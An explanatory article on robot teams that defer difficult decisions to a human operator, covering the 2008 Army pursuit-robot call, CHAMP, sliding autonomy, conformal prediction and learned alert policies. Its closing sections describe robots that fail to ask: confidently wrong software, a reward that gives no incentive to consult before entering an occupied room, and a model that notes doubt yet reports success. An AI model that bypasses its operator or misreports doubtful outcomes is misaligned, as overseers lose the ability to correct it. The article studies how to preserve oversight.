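# Robot teams that report to a human operator and defer on difficult decisions

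## What it means for a robot team to report to a human and defer

A robot team that reports to a human operator does most of its work without supervision but defers on certain decisions, which means that it hands them to the operator and then acts on the answer. The operator also receives the team's reports and responds to its requests for help. The robots work mostly on their own because one person cannot steer several at once, but they still need an operator because they handle some situations badly. Engineers have proposed such teams for search and rescue, firefighting, reconnaissance and guarding buildings. A difficult decision is one that the designers want a human to make, either because the robot is likely to get it wrong or because a human ought to be responsible for it.

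### The US Army's call of 2008

In 2008 the US Army invited small companies to develop a "Multi-Robot Pursuit System". Three to five robots, each weighing less than 100 kilograms, would work with a human operator to search a building for "a non-cooperative human subject", meaning a person who does not want to be found. The invitation was topic A08-204 of Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that pays small firms for research.

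Violet Planet's blog post *Non-Cooperative Human Subjects* (2008) reproduces the call at length. Matching quotations appear in *US forces want man-hunting robot wolfpacks*, an article on the British technology news site The Register, and in *Packs of Robots Will Hunt Down Uncooperative Humans*, a Slashdot forum post by Ostracus. The blog's copy is therefore probably faithful, although it is the only source here for the wording about difficult choices. The Department of Defense's *DoD SBIR/STTR Solicitations*, an official index that does not list individual topics, shows a round of calls that closed on 24 September 2008, which fits The Register's dating.

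The main research task was to plan the robots' movements to maximise the chance of finding the person. This is harder than searching for an object, because a person can slip back into a room that a robot has already checked. Some robots may have to hold doorways while others advance, so the Army wanted software that kept track of lines of sight and the limits of radios and sensors.

The Army expected that the robots would sometimes need help. A robot might be unable to cross an obstacle or to decide what to do "when confronted with difficult choices", or the team might have too few members to search well. The system "should flag the operator when assistance is required".

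Software can detect some of these shortfalls fairly easily. A robot can detect that it is stuck by comparing the movement it commanded with the movement it measured, and a planner can check whether there are enough robots for the doorways. There is no similar check for whether a choice is difficult. A robot choosing between two corridors will rank them by some score whether the choice is trivial or grave, and the score alone does not indicate whether a person should decide.

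The Army did not define "difficult" or say who would decide that a choice was difficult, whether the engineers before the mission, the robot during it, or an operator watching a screen. Bidders were to work out the operator's role as part of the research. They could submit written questions, which the Army would answer publicly, but the call itself did not say what made a good request from a robot. It required a prototype, a report and a demonstration in a suitable indoor environment, but set no target for how often the robots should ask or how often they should ask about the right things. Its stated aims were to find the person and, if the operator joined the search, to reduce the operator's chance of meeting that person. They did not mention the risk of mistaking a frightened resident for the wanted person.

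### What critics and defenders made of it

When New Scientist covered the call in October 2008, its reporter Paul Marks asked two British academics for comment. Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, a specialist in police and military technology, saw the beginnings of robots that could "hunt down humans like a pack of dogs". He expected them to become autonomous and armed once the software worked, and to carry sensors that detect human breath and heartbeats. *Slamhounds on My Trail…* (2008), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, soon relayed his statement to international lawyers.

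Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, linked the call to Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation project that in his account aimed to place a large robot force under a single soldier. He was worried partly because armed forces want robots that keep working when the radio link fails, and an armed robot could not then consult anyone. Violet Planet quotes him as saying that "it will decide who to kill".

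The call does not mention weapons, and the commercial uses it lists are search and rescue, firefighting, reconnaissance and the detection of biological, chemical and radiation hazards. Wright and Sharkey were forecasting, but they had some grounds, since the robot maker iRobot had agreed the year before to mount stun weapons from Taser International on its military robots. The military also funded related projects. The Department of Defense's *Human and Unmanned Teams for Tracking Elusive Dismounts (HUNTED)* (2008) records an award of $239,979 for research on tracking people on foot. Another award record, *Collaborative Engagement with Unmanned Systems* (2008), shows that the Army paid iRobot $729,247 for work that started from a complaint that each unmanned surveillance system needed its own operator.

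The Register mocked the alarm but argued seriously that human soldiers clearing houses also kill by mistake, because they are in danger and put speed ahead of getting it right. Armies short of soldiers often destroy the whole building instead. If one soldier could clear a house with robots, fewer houses might be bombed, and a soldier who never meets the suspect might make fewer mistakes out of fear. The Register also doubted that the project mattered much, calling it a job-creation effort for small firms and pointing out that ground robots of the time would lose any gunfight indoors.

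Neither side offered error rates for soldiers or robots. Their disagreement depends largely on whether the soldier actually makes the decision. The benefit that The Register described comes from a person who can judge calmly at a distance, so it requires the robots to hand the judgement over to that person. The harm that Sharkey described arises when the robots cannot do this.

### What Aptima said CHAMP would do

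In June 2012 Aptima, a company that works on how people and machines share tasks, announced software called Coordinating with Humans by Adjustable-autonomy for Multirobot Pursuit, or CHAMP. "Adjustable autonomy" means that control can pass between the person and the robots during a mission. Aptima did not cite topic A08-204 in the announcement, but the name and task match, and the customer was an Army vehicle research centre.

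According to the company's text in *HIDDEN ENEMIES* (BATTLESPACE Updates, 2012), the robots would map a building, share the map and search the building either independently or under closer human direction. A robot that found someone might alert the soldiers through their headsets while guarding the space. Other robots would search new areas or cover the patrol as it advanced. Jeanine Ayers, the project manager, said that soldiers wanted one person to control many robots and could not be expected to constantly look down at a control device. Defense Daily reported that Aptima would demonstrate CHAMP that week at the Army's Fort Benning in Georgia.

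This design is mostly about reporting and only a little about deference. The one message Aptima described reports a detection, an event its engineers had chosen beforehand. Aptima's announcement gives no example of a robot telling the soldiers that it does not know what to do. The published results concern speed. In *Coordinating with Humans by Adjustable-Autonomy for Multirobot Pursuit (CHAMP)*, Dumond, Ayers and colleagues (2012) found in preliminary simulations that the system was faster than traditional search and pursuit algorithms. That does not show whether a team would ask its operator about the right things.

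### The five steps of deference

Suppose a robot in such a team reaches a half-open door and its sensors detect someone behind it. The person may be the one the soldiers are looking for, or may live there. For the operator to decide what happens next, the robot has to notice that the decision is difficult, ask, wait, receive an answer and act on it.

To notice that a decision is difficult, a robot must perceive the facts that make it difficult, and its software must treat those facts as a reason to ask. A robot that mistakes a person for a coat on a hook won't register that there is a decision to hand over. Perception was a weak point for small military robots. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016), an Army Research Laboratory review of work on squads of three to ten robots, identified the main open problem in detecting people and gunfire as finding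 enough of the real cases without too many false alarms. The trigger is the rule or learned model that decides when to send a request. Its errors are missed cases, where the robot makes a difficult decision without asking, and needless requests, where the robot asks about something it could have decided well.

To ask an operator for a decision, a robot needs a working link and a message the operator can use. Young and Kott describe communications in cities and mountains as highly unreliable, and a radio transmission can also reveal a robot's position to an enemy. An operator who learns only that a robot needs help at a map coordinate knows too little to tell a suspect from a resident.

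While a robot waits for the operator's decision, it needs something acceptable to do, which engineers call a default action. The situation also has to stay stable until the operator answers. CHAMP's robot guards the space where it found someone, which keeps the person contained but takes one robot out of the search. Stopping can itself be harmful, for instance when a robot blocks the only corridor soldiers could leave by.

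Robots that defer a decision need a person who is free to answer and understands the scene. In Young and Kott's example, an infantry platoon clears a building and leaves behind three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors to hold it. The operator is a soldier on foot who has moved on to the next building and probably still has to fight, so a request may arrive when reading it is dangerous.

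To act on the operator's answer, a robot must be able to interpret it and must accept the operator's authority, and the answer must still fit the situation. Interpreting what a person says can be difficult. In an example from Young and Kott, a person tells the robots to watch a shed at the back before they have mapped anything that corresponds to a shed. In *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*, Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues require that robots be able to respond to authorised humans whenever necessary, whether the human steers directly, gives detailed instructions or offers only general guidance. Such a robot must also be able to tell who is authorised.

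All five steps have to succeed, so moderate reliability at each step gives poor reliability overall. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). To reach 95 per cent overall, each step would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, because real failures are not independent. For example, a wall that blocks the request will also block the reply.

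Some failures are also easier to spot than others. An unanswered request to the operator leaves a record that someone can examine later, but when the robots miss a case they should have deferred, the log may show only an ordinary decision.

### Fixed lists and the robot's own selection

Designers can settle in advance which decisions belong to the operator, or they can have the robot pick them out as it works.

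A fixed list might require a robot to ask before it leaves the building, moves an object with its arm or enters a room with a person in it. Young and Kott describe one way to build such a list, a system called KAoS. A person writes policies in a formal language that relates actions to circumstances, and software enforces them on the robots. People can read and argue over the rules before the mission. A list also suits decisions that a human ought to be responsible for, however capable the robot is. Even if a robot were better than a soldier at telling suspects from residents, its designers might reserve the use of force for the soldier.

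A list of when to ask only partly solves the problem of noticing. Software can enforce "ask before moving the arm" by intercepting the robot's own command every time. But "ask before entering a room with a person in it" fails if the robot doesn't detect the person. Lists can also trigger unnecessary requests and miss necessary ones. A rule to ask at every closed door would produce forty requests for forty empty offices, and the list would still omit any hazard that nobody thought of.

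Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) took the other approach in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, for teams of many drones and a few people. Their software explicitly represents the roles in the team and reasons about them to work out when human input may be useful. A small program then carries the open decision around the group and either obtains a human's input or makes the decision itself. Such a system can request help in situations that no one listed in advance. But human control then depends on the software's estimate of when a human would help, and if it wrongly estimates that one wouldn't, it doesn't consult the operator. Many of the hard problems in deference come from this dependence, including whether a robot can recognise difficulty at all.

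The operator can also decide which tasks to delegate. Young and Kott describe a method in which a person chooses a "play", a ready-made plan of coordinated actions, then goes through its tasks, keeps some and delegates the rest. A human therefore judges what to delegate, but does so at the start of the mission, before knowing what the robots will find.

To meet the Army's 2008 call, robots would need both a list of situations to refer to the operator and their own judgment about when else to ask. The list could include impassable obstacles and encounters with people, but it could not include all the "difficult choices" in a building whose layout and dangers nobody knows beforehand.

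### Human in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and armed forces often describe human control with three phrases. A human is in the loop when the machine needs that person's approval for each action. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts without anyone approving its actions or watching to stop it. The phrases are best known from arguments over weapons policy, but they also apply to unarmed machines.

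Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance, keeps a human in the loop in the strictest way, because every movement starts with that person's command. Young and Kott mention a PackBot, a small ground robot, that can be teleoperated or can follow waypoints and avoid obstacles by itself. Dumond and colleagues write that CHAMP's operator may let the robots search autonomously or may keep control and direct them where needed. An operator who hands over the search but keeps watching and can take it back is on the loop. The U.S. Army has offered companies $1.6 million to make automated drone landings more precise "without the need for a human in the loop". If nobody watching can abort the landing, the human is out of the loop for that manoeuvre, even if a person plans the rest of the flight.

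The phrases therefore describe the operator's role in one action at a time, and that role changes as a team that defers does its work. While the robots search, the operator is on the loop, or out of it if busy elsewhere. When a robot requests a decision, the operator is in the loop for that decision. An operator on the loop has to notice when something is going wrong, but a robot that defers takes over that job, so the operator can look away.

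## How a robot decides to ask for help

The simplest triggers for asking for help compare a single measurement of the robot's situation with a fixed threshold. Others estimate how likely the robot is to be wrong, and the most elaborate also estimate whether the operator could do better.

### Fixed thresholds

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared two typical threshold rules with their own method. Their robot explored unfamiliar ground while an operator supervised it remotely. Under the first rule, the robot asked for help when it had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, a sign that it was stuck. Under the second, it asked when the area it had explored had not grown for 10 seconds, which catches a robot that keeps driving over ground it has already covered. Under both rules,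 the robot sent a generic message asking the operator to step in.

Engineers can predict when such rules will trigger a request and explain afterwards why they did, but choosing their numerical settings is harder. If the waiting time is too short, the robot sends needless requests whenever it pauses to plan a route, and if it is too long, a stuck robot stands idle. Jiang and colleagues tried many combinations of values on a separate set of missions and kept the best one.

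These two rules measure progress, so tuning cannot make them detect a robot that is driving quickly into the wrong room. They also don't account for whether the operator could help, so a robot that is about to back out of a dead end by itself sends the same message as one that is stuck under a pipe.

### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of asking

A request is worth sending if it is cheaper, on average, than letting the robot decide. Let C be the cost of a wrong decision and a the cost of asking, which includes the delay and the interruption to the operator. Let p be the probability that the robot would decide wrongly and q the probability that the operator would. If the robot decides, the expected cost is pC. If it asks, the expected cost is qC + a. The robot should therefore ask when pC > qC + a, or, dividing by C, when

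p > q + a/C.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule, known as Chow's reject option, for machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear one instead of guessing. His version assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. The term q extends the rule to cases where the person who takes over can also be wrong.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100, asking for help carries a penalty of 3, and the operator is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The expected penalty for asking is then 5 + 3 = 8, so the robot should ask when its own chance of error exceeds 8 per cent. If the operator is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. A robot with a 12 per cent chance of error should ask the first operator, but decide for itself if only the second is available.

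The threshold also depends on how serious an error would be. If an error costs only 10 and the other numbers are the same as in the first case, the threshold is 5 + 30 = 35 per cent. A single setting such as "ask when less than 90 per cent confident" would therefore make a robot ask needlessly about trivial decisions and fail to ask about some grave ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how software built on language models estimates its own uncertainty, recommends separate calibration for decisions whose failures differ in severity.

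To use the rule, designers have to assign a number to the harm each error would do. This is feasible for a wasted trip down a corridor but much harder for mistaking a resident for a suspect. As C grows, a/C shrinks towards zero, and the rule approaches asking whenever the operator is more likely than the robot to be right. However grave the decision, the rule never requires a robot to consult an operator who is less accurate than it is, so designers still need a fixed list of decisions that a human ought to answer for.

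The rule also needs a calibrated estimate of p, which means that of the decisions given an 8 per cent chance of error, about 8 in 100 turn out wrong. If the software estimates 2 per cent when the true figure is 20, a robot with a threshold of 8 per cent will not ask for help when it should. The remaining methods differ mainly in how they obtain this estimate or work without one.

### Sliding autonomy

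One way to estimate how well the robot and the operator will do is to record how well they did before. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), Sellner, Heger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with three robots that built a square frame from beams and connectors, as practice for assembling structures in orbit. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held the connectors still, and an arm on a wheeled base inserted the beams. "Sliding autonomy" is the group's term for adjustable autonomy.

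Most tasks had two parts, an action and the monitoring of that action, and the operator could take over either one. For example, when the camera robot lost sight of a marker on the equipment, the operator could steer the camera, since a person has a better idea of where to look. The software still did the monitoring, because the operator could not easily tell when it had detected the marker.

At the start of each task and after each failure, the software estimated how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt and how long it would take if the operator did, then assigned the attempt to whichever was expected to be faster. For each estimate, it multiplied the probability of success by the average duration of a successful attempt. It then added the probability of failure multiplied by the sum of the duration of a failed attempt and the expected time to finish the task from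 there.

Suppose a robot has a 70 per cent chance of docking a beam, taking 60 seconds if it succeeds and losing 100 seconds if it fails. The operator would always succeed in 120 seconds. If the robot tries first and the operator takes over after a failure, the job takes an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (100 + 120) = 108 seconds. This is less than 120, so the robot should try. If its chance of success drops to 30 per cent after one failure, a second attempt would bring the average time from that point to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (100 + 120) = 172 seconds, so the robot should ask for help. Sellner and colleagues kept separate records for each number of earlier failures because, in their experience, one failure was a good predictor of another.

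They also kept records for each operator. For a novice, the software used a learning curve to predict how long the next attempt would take. After about 15 to 20 attempts at a task, it treated the operator as an expert and used the average time instead. The same robot might therefore ask a skilled operator for help more often than a weak one.

Sellner and colleagues had planned to test the system with outsiders, but after 14 hours of training they were still three times slower than experts, so two project members served as operators instead. Working alone, the robots completed a side of the frame in 75 per cent of attempts. Full manual control averaged 96 per cent but took 729 to 911 seconds per side, compared with 437 to 492 seconds for every arrangement that included some autonomy. In one of these arrangements, only the robots could start a handover, and the operator did another task with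 the video off while listening for an alert. With one of the two operators, the success rate in this arrangement was no higher than when the robots worked alone. Sellner and colleagues explain that the operator can do little to improve the success rate this way unless the robots detect the failures they need help with.

The group acknowledged other weaknesses in the method. An operator who tried to hand a task back would probably receive it again at once, because the software would repeat its calculation and reach the same result. If control switched near the end of a task, the new controller got credit for a very fast finish, which distorted the records. The software also ignored the operator's workload, so it could ask one person for help with several tasks at once. It minimised only time, and the group left a fuller cost model, with prices for labour and repairs, to future work.

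### Conformal prediction

Sliding autonomy needs records of many attempts at the same task, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may never have received a particular instruction before. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for such robots. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate.

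In the running example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, first writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It then has the model choose among the letters A to E and uses the probability of each letter as the score for that option. These scores alone would be a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help, because language models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

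To correct for this, engineers collect calibration cases, which are example situations with the right option marked. For each case, they subtract the model's score for the right option from 1, so a high number means the model gave that option a low score. They sort these numbers from low to high and choose a tolerable failure rate ε. With N cases, they pick the number at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, which is a quantile written as q̂. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the operator the remaining options and asks for a choice.

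With 19 calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate of 10 per cent, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the eighteenth number is 0.8, the software keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the robot scores the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, it keeps both and asks for help. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and that option scored 0.9, no other option could reach 0.2, and the robot would act.

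The guarantee follows from how the new situation's number ranks among those of the 19 calibration cases. If the new situation comes from the same source as those cases, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible positions. In 18 of these it is no higher than q̂, which puts the right option in the set, so the set contains the right option at least 90 per cent of the time. If the operator always picks correctly, the robot also chooses the right step at least 90 per cent of the time.

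This argument does not assume that the model is accurate. A worse model gives lower scores to right answers, which lowers the threshold for including an option in the set, so the set contains more options and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues observed this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was biased towards options D and E. The planner still met its target of 85 per cent, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also finds that poor scores produce large, uninformative sets and too many requests. Improving the scores before the conformal step, with a method inspired by statistical models of what people intend, lowered the rate of requests.

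For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences. They took the lowest score the model gave to a right option in each sequence and used these scores to set one threshold, so that the guarantee covers the entire plan. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it had been told only in part. The target was 75 per cent, and the robot succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which adds up the uncorrected scores, asked for help at 72 per cent of steps and succeeded about as often.

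The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those where the robot asks for help, so the robot's success rate when it acts alone can be lower than the target. A robot with a target of 85 per cent is allowed 15 failures in every 100 cases. If it asks for help in two-thirds of cases, all 15 failures could fall among the 33 where it acts alone. It would then be wrong in nearly half of its unaided decisions without breaking the guarantee, and an operator who sees only the requests would not know.

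The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A guarantee calibrated in office kitchens does not extend to a smoke-filled warehouse, and the robot may fail to ask for help in such unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that the assumption is less plausible when decisions follow one another, since what a robot does now affects what it encounters next. Calibrating on whole sequences of decisions helps only if new missions resemble the calibration missions. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the operator answers accurately. In terms of the cost rule, they set q to zero.

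### Later methods for movements and teams

Some newer robots have no list of options to score because they use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional program to predict how far the model's next movement would be from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the predicted gap exceeds a threshold.

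A small deviation may be harmless in open space but ruin a task near a shelf edge, so the gap does not measure how often the robot will fail. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues therefore ran a set of complete calibration tasks with each candidate threshold and counted the failures. They kept the thresholds with failure counts too low to be plausibly due to luck, then chose the one that produced the fewest requests for help.

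Asking for help raised the average success of one of the three models tested in simulation from 62.8 to 72.0 per cent. Asking just as often but at random moments raised it only to 65.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. However, the model asked at 49 per cent of decision points, and the expert that answered was another trained program. A human who had to answer that often would be supplying about half of the robot's movements, which is close to steering it.

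Liu and colleagues also stored the expert's corrections as examples for the robot to use later. The robot then succeeded more often and asked for help less. After each addition, they set a new threshold using new calibration tasks, because the added examples had changed how the robot behaved and the old threshold might no longer have met the target.

Asking can also be one of several actions that would reduce the robot's uncertainty. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), one version of the robot's software searches through sequences of actions, weighing the information each would bring against its penalty, which includes a penalty for interacting with a person. This extends the cost rule, under which a robot can only decide now or ask now. A robot that plans this way could look behind an obstacle before interrupting anyone.

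Robot teams pose a further difficulty because the number of possible joint decisions grows exponentially with the number of robots. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) considered robots that each choose among 28 actions. A single planner for the whole team would have to choose among 784 joint options for two robots and about 5 × 10²¹ for 15. Wang and colleagues instead let the robots choose in turn. Each robot has its own language model, receives a record of its teammates' choices and forms its own set of plausible actions. This also lets the operator see which robot is unsure.

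An unsure robot first asks the whole team to choose again in a different order. In one example, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot could not decide whether to go to the bottle or the fridge. When another robot chose first, its set of options contained only the fridge. If a fixed number of reorderings fail, the robot asks the operator for help. Wang and colleagues tried reordering in five uncertain cases, and it resolved two. They argue that reordering preserves the guarantee because the calibration cases can also include different orders, but they switched it off in their main test of success rates.

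That test covered 110 simulated household missions with between one and 15 robots. With a target of 90 per cent and GPT-3.5 as the model, the teams produced correct plans in 94.6 per cent of cases and needed the operator for 4.4 per cent of decisions. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker model, they needed the operator for 25 per cent. In a separate two-robot comparison with the weaker model and the same target, the help rate was 29 per cent when the robots chose in turn and 88 per cent when a single planner chose for both. These results assume a known map and robots that carry out every action without error, conditions that the Army's 2008 pursuit team could not have relied on.

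Conformal prediction can also reduce the number of messages that robots send each other. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it in simulated homes where robots searched for objects on each other's behalf. A robot reports an object to a teammate only if the language model's relevance score for that object passes a calibrated threshold. This reduces distraction within the team, but it does not determine which decisions to refer to an operator.

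### An alert policy learned from past missions

The CSIRO group's trigger for asking for help depends partly on an estimate of whether the operator's answer will be any good. None of the conformal methods makes this estimate. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy, a rule learned from data, to decide when an exploring robot should send an alert. The operator could ignore the alert or respond by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

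The policy's input covers current and recent conditions. It includes the robot's speed and change of position, the area explored, the time since the last alert and a series of local maps showing how difficult the nearby ground is to cross. The policy can use this history to detect a gradual loss of progress that a single reading would not show. It outputs one value for continuing and one for alerting the operator, and the robot takes the action with the higher value.

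During training, the same network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful help would be. It learned the first from periods when the robot was not following a person's waypoint, and the second from how much new area the robot explored after past interventions. Learning to make these predictions pushes the network to represent the facts it needs to decide well whether to send an alert, although the predictions don't directly determine that decision.

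The training data came from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like spaces. Jiang and colleagues added artificial interventions, generated by a model of how novices and experts place waypoints. They had built that model from a study of 27 people. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns from recorded actions and their rewards without trying new actions. The training method lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, because the records contain few examples to learn from.

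The reward determines what such a policy learns. At each step the robot earned +1 if it had explored new area and −1 if it had not. An alert that led to an intervention and then to progress earned

1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the area gained. An intervention without progress earned −1. If the operator did not respond, the alert earned −1 when the robot made progress anyway, which marked it as needless, and +1 when the robot stayed stuck, since it had been right to ask.

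For any positive gain, the formula gives a reward between 6 and 11, so even a barely useful intervention is worth at least six times as much as a step of unaided progress. The reward levels off quickly. With area in square metres, a gain of 5 gives a reward of 10.9 and a gain of 50 gives 11. Unlike the cost rule, which penalises every request, this reward penalises only alerts that brought no progress or proved needless, so a successful alert carries no penalty however busy the operator was.

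A robot that makes progress after a human intervenes might have recovered anyway. To test whether intervention helped, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation from closely matched starting points, once with human intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

They then compared the policy with simpler triggers on new simulated maps. With expert-like help, the robot explored 199 square metres under the threshold rules and 232 under the learned policy. With novice-like help, it explored 190 and 217. Another trigger used the two predictions directly, sending an alert when the robot's expected progress on its own was below 0.2 and expected usefulness was above 0.2, on scales from 0 to 1. With this trigger, the robot explored 219 square metres with expert-like help and 205 with novice-like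 help. This one-line rule achieved more than half of the learned policy's improvement over the threshold rules, but the full policy was still significantly better.

In the physical trial, 20 people supervised a Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject the labels, so they could not watch the robot continuously.

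| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX score) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14 per cent more than with threshold alerts and 19 per cent more than with none, both statistically significant differences. It also sent about a third fewer alerts than with threshold alerts. Participants reported the lowest workload with learned alerts on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration. Recovery time did not differ significantly. More than a third of the learned alerts still did not lead to an intervention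 followed by progress.

Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that threshold alerts scored slightly higher on trust because they match what people already look for, such as a robot that has stopped. Participants said they relied mainly on such cues when deciding whether to intervene. A learned alert can arrive before any obvious cue appears, so the reason for it may be harder to recognise. The trial had only 20 participants and the difference was small, so it cannot show whether learned alerts reduce trust.

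The operators in the trial were mostly novices, and each supervised a single robot in one environment on one kind of task. Jiang and colleagues leave teams, where several robots compete for one operator's attention, to future work. The logs did not allow a reliable comparison by type of failure, so it is unclear which problems the policy handled well. All the alerts concerned navigation, and both the reward and the measure of useful help depended on newly explored area. The data contained no moral choices, such as whether to enter a room where a frightened person is hiding. A robot trained on this reward would earn +1 for exploring that room and would have no incentive to ask first.

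## Why a robot may fail to recognise a difficult decision

A trigger for deferring to the operator can respond only to something the robot measures. Some difficulties clearly change the measurements, such as when the robot stops moving. When a difficulty doesn't change them, the robot makes a decision that its designers meant for a human.

### Kinds of difficulty and the signals they leave

A stuck robot is usually easy to detect, but less so if it keeps moving. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting failure in robots steered by vision-language-action models. On some tasks, the robots kept retrying one action or fell back on default movements that did not fit the scene. Checking whether the model's successive plans agreed tended to catch fewer of these failures than measuring how far the values in the model's last layer had drifted from their normal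 range. This is probably because a robot in a loop keeps producing the same plan, so its plans agree.

The check on successive plans worked well in unfamiliar situations, where the robots often moved in rapid jerks. Unfamiliarity therefore tends to be detectable, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. New wallpaper makes a room unfamiliar without making any decision in it harder. A robot can also face a serious decision in a corridor just like those in its training data.

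An unclear sensor reading often gives two labels similar scores. If the software scores a shape in a dark room 0.50 for a person and 0.45 for a coat on a hook, the small gap is a reason to ask the operator. But some models give a firm answer even when the evidence is unclear. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) had models that interpret images and text judge recordings of robot arms. They also read the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. The reasoning often identified the doubtful point, but the model still judged the attempt a success. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning noted that the toy might not be inside but did not resolve the doubt. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected only a small share of the errors by hand, so they do not estimate how frequently this happens.

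A robot can detect that its orders conflict if the conflict lies in the orders themselves. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) opens with a robot that receives contradictory orders from two people, and considers whether it should obey its owner, the more powerful person or the one with the more ethical request. Choosing between the orders may be hard, but a planner can establish that no plan satisfies both. Other orders conflict only in certain places. A robot can follow both "search every room" and "do not disturb residents" in an empty office block, but not in a block of flats at night. If it cannot tell the two buildings apart, it will not detect the conflict.

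A robot may have no signal that a choice is morally or legally grave. Suppose its camera software labels a figure "man with a rifle" with 98 per cent confidence, and the label is correct. The man may be a farmer, a guard or a soldier about to surrender. None of these possibilities lowers the score, because it measures only the software's confidence that the picture shows a man with a rifle.

Engineers cannot easily program a robot to label people as civilians or combatants. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, Suchman (2016) argues that there is no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into a recognition algorithm. The law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, and combatants now often fight without uniforms. Better cameras would not solve this problem, because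 a sharper image of a man with a rifle does not show why he has it.

### Confident error

In the rifle example, the software is right about what it measures. Software can also be wrong and highly confident, and good calibration does not rule this out. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c,

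where C is the confidence that the robot reports and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. To measure how far a robot falls short of this, they sort its attempts by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size and calculate the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group. The average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

Calibration error compares a robot's confidence with its average accuracy, so it can hide a group of bad cases. Suppose a robot reports 95 per cent confidence in every decision. Nine-tenths of its decisions concern ordinary rooms, where it is right 99 per cent of the time, and one-tenth concern cluttered rooms, where it is right 59 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, which matches its confidence, so its calibration error is zero. Yet in cluttered rooms it is wrong 41 per cent of the time, though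 it still reports 95 per cent confidence.

The same robot becomes miscalibrated when the mix of rooms changes. In a building where half the rooms are cluttered, it is right 79 per cent of the time but still reports 95 per cent confidence. Its software has not changed, so it will not ask for help more often.

Failure detectors for real robots have shown this problem. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a small program to predict from the internal values of a vision-language-action model whether the robot was about to fail. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, examined such detectors under clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. A threshold set under the old conditions could become unreliable, and warnings could come late or not at all.

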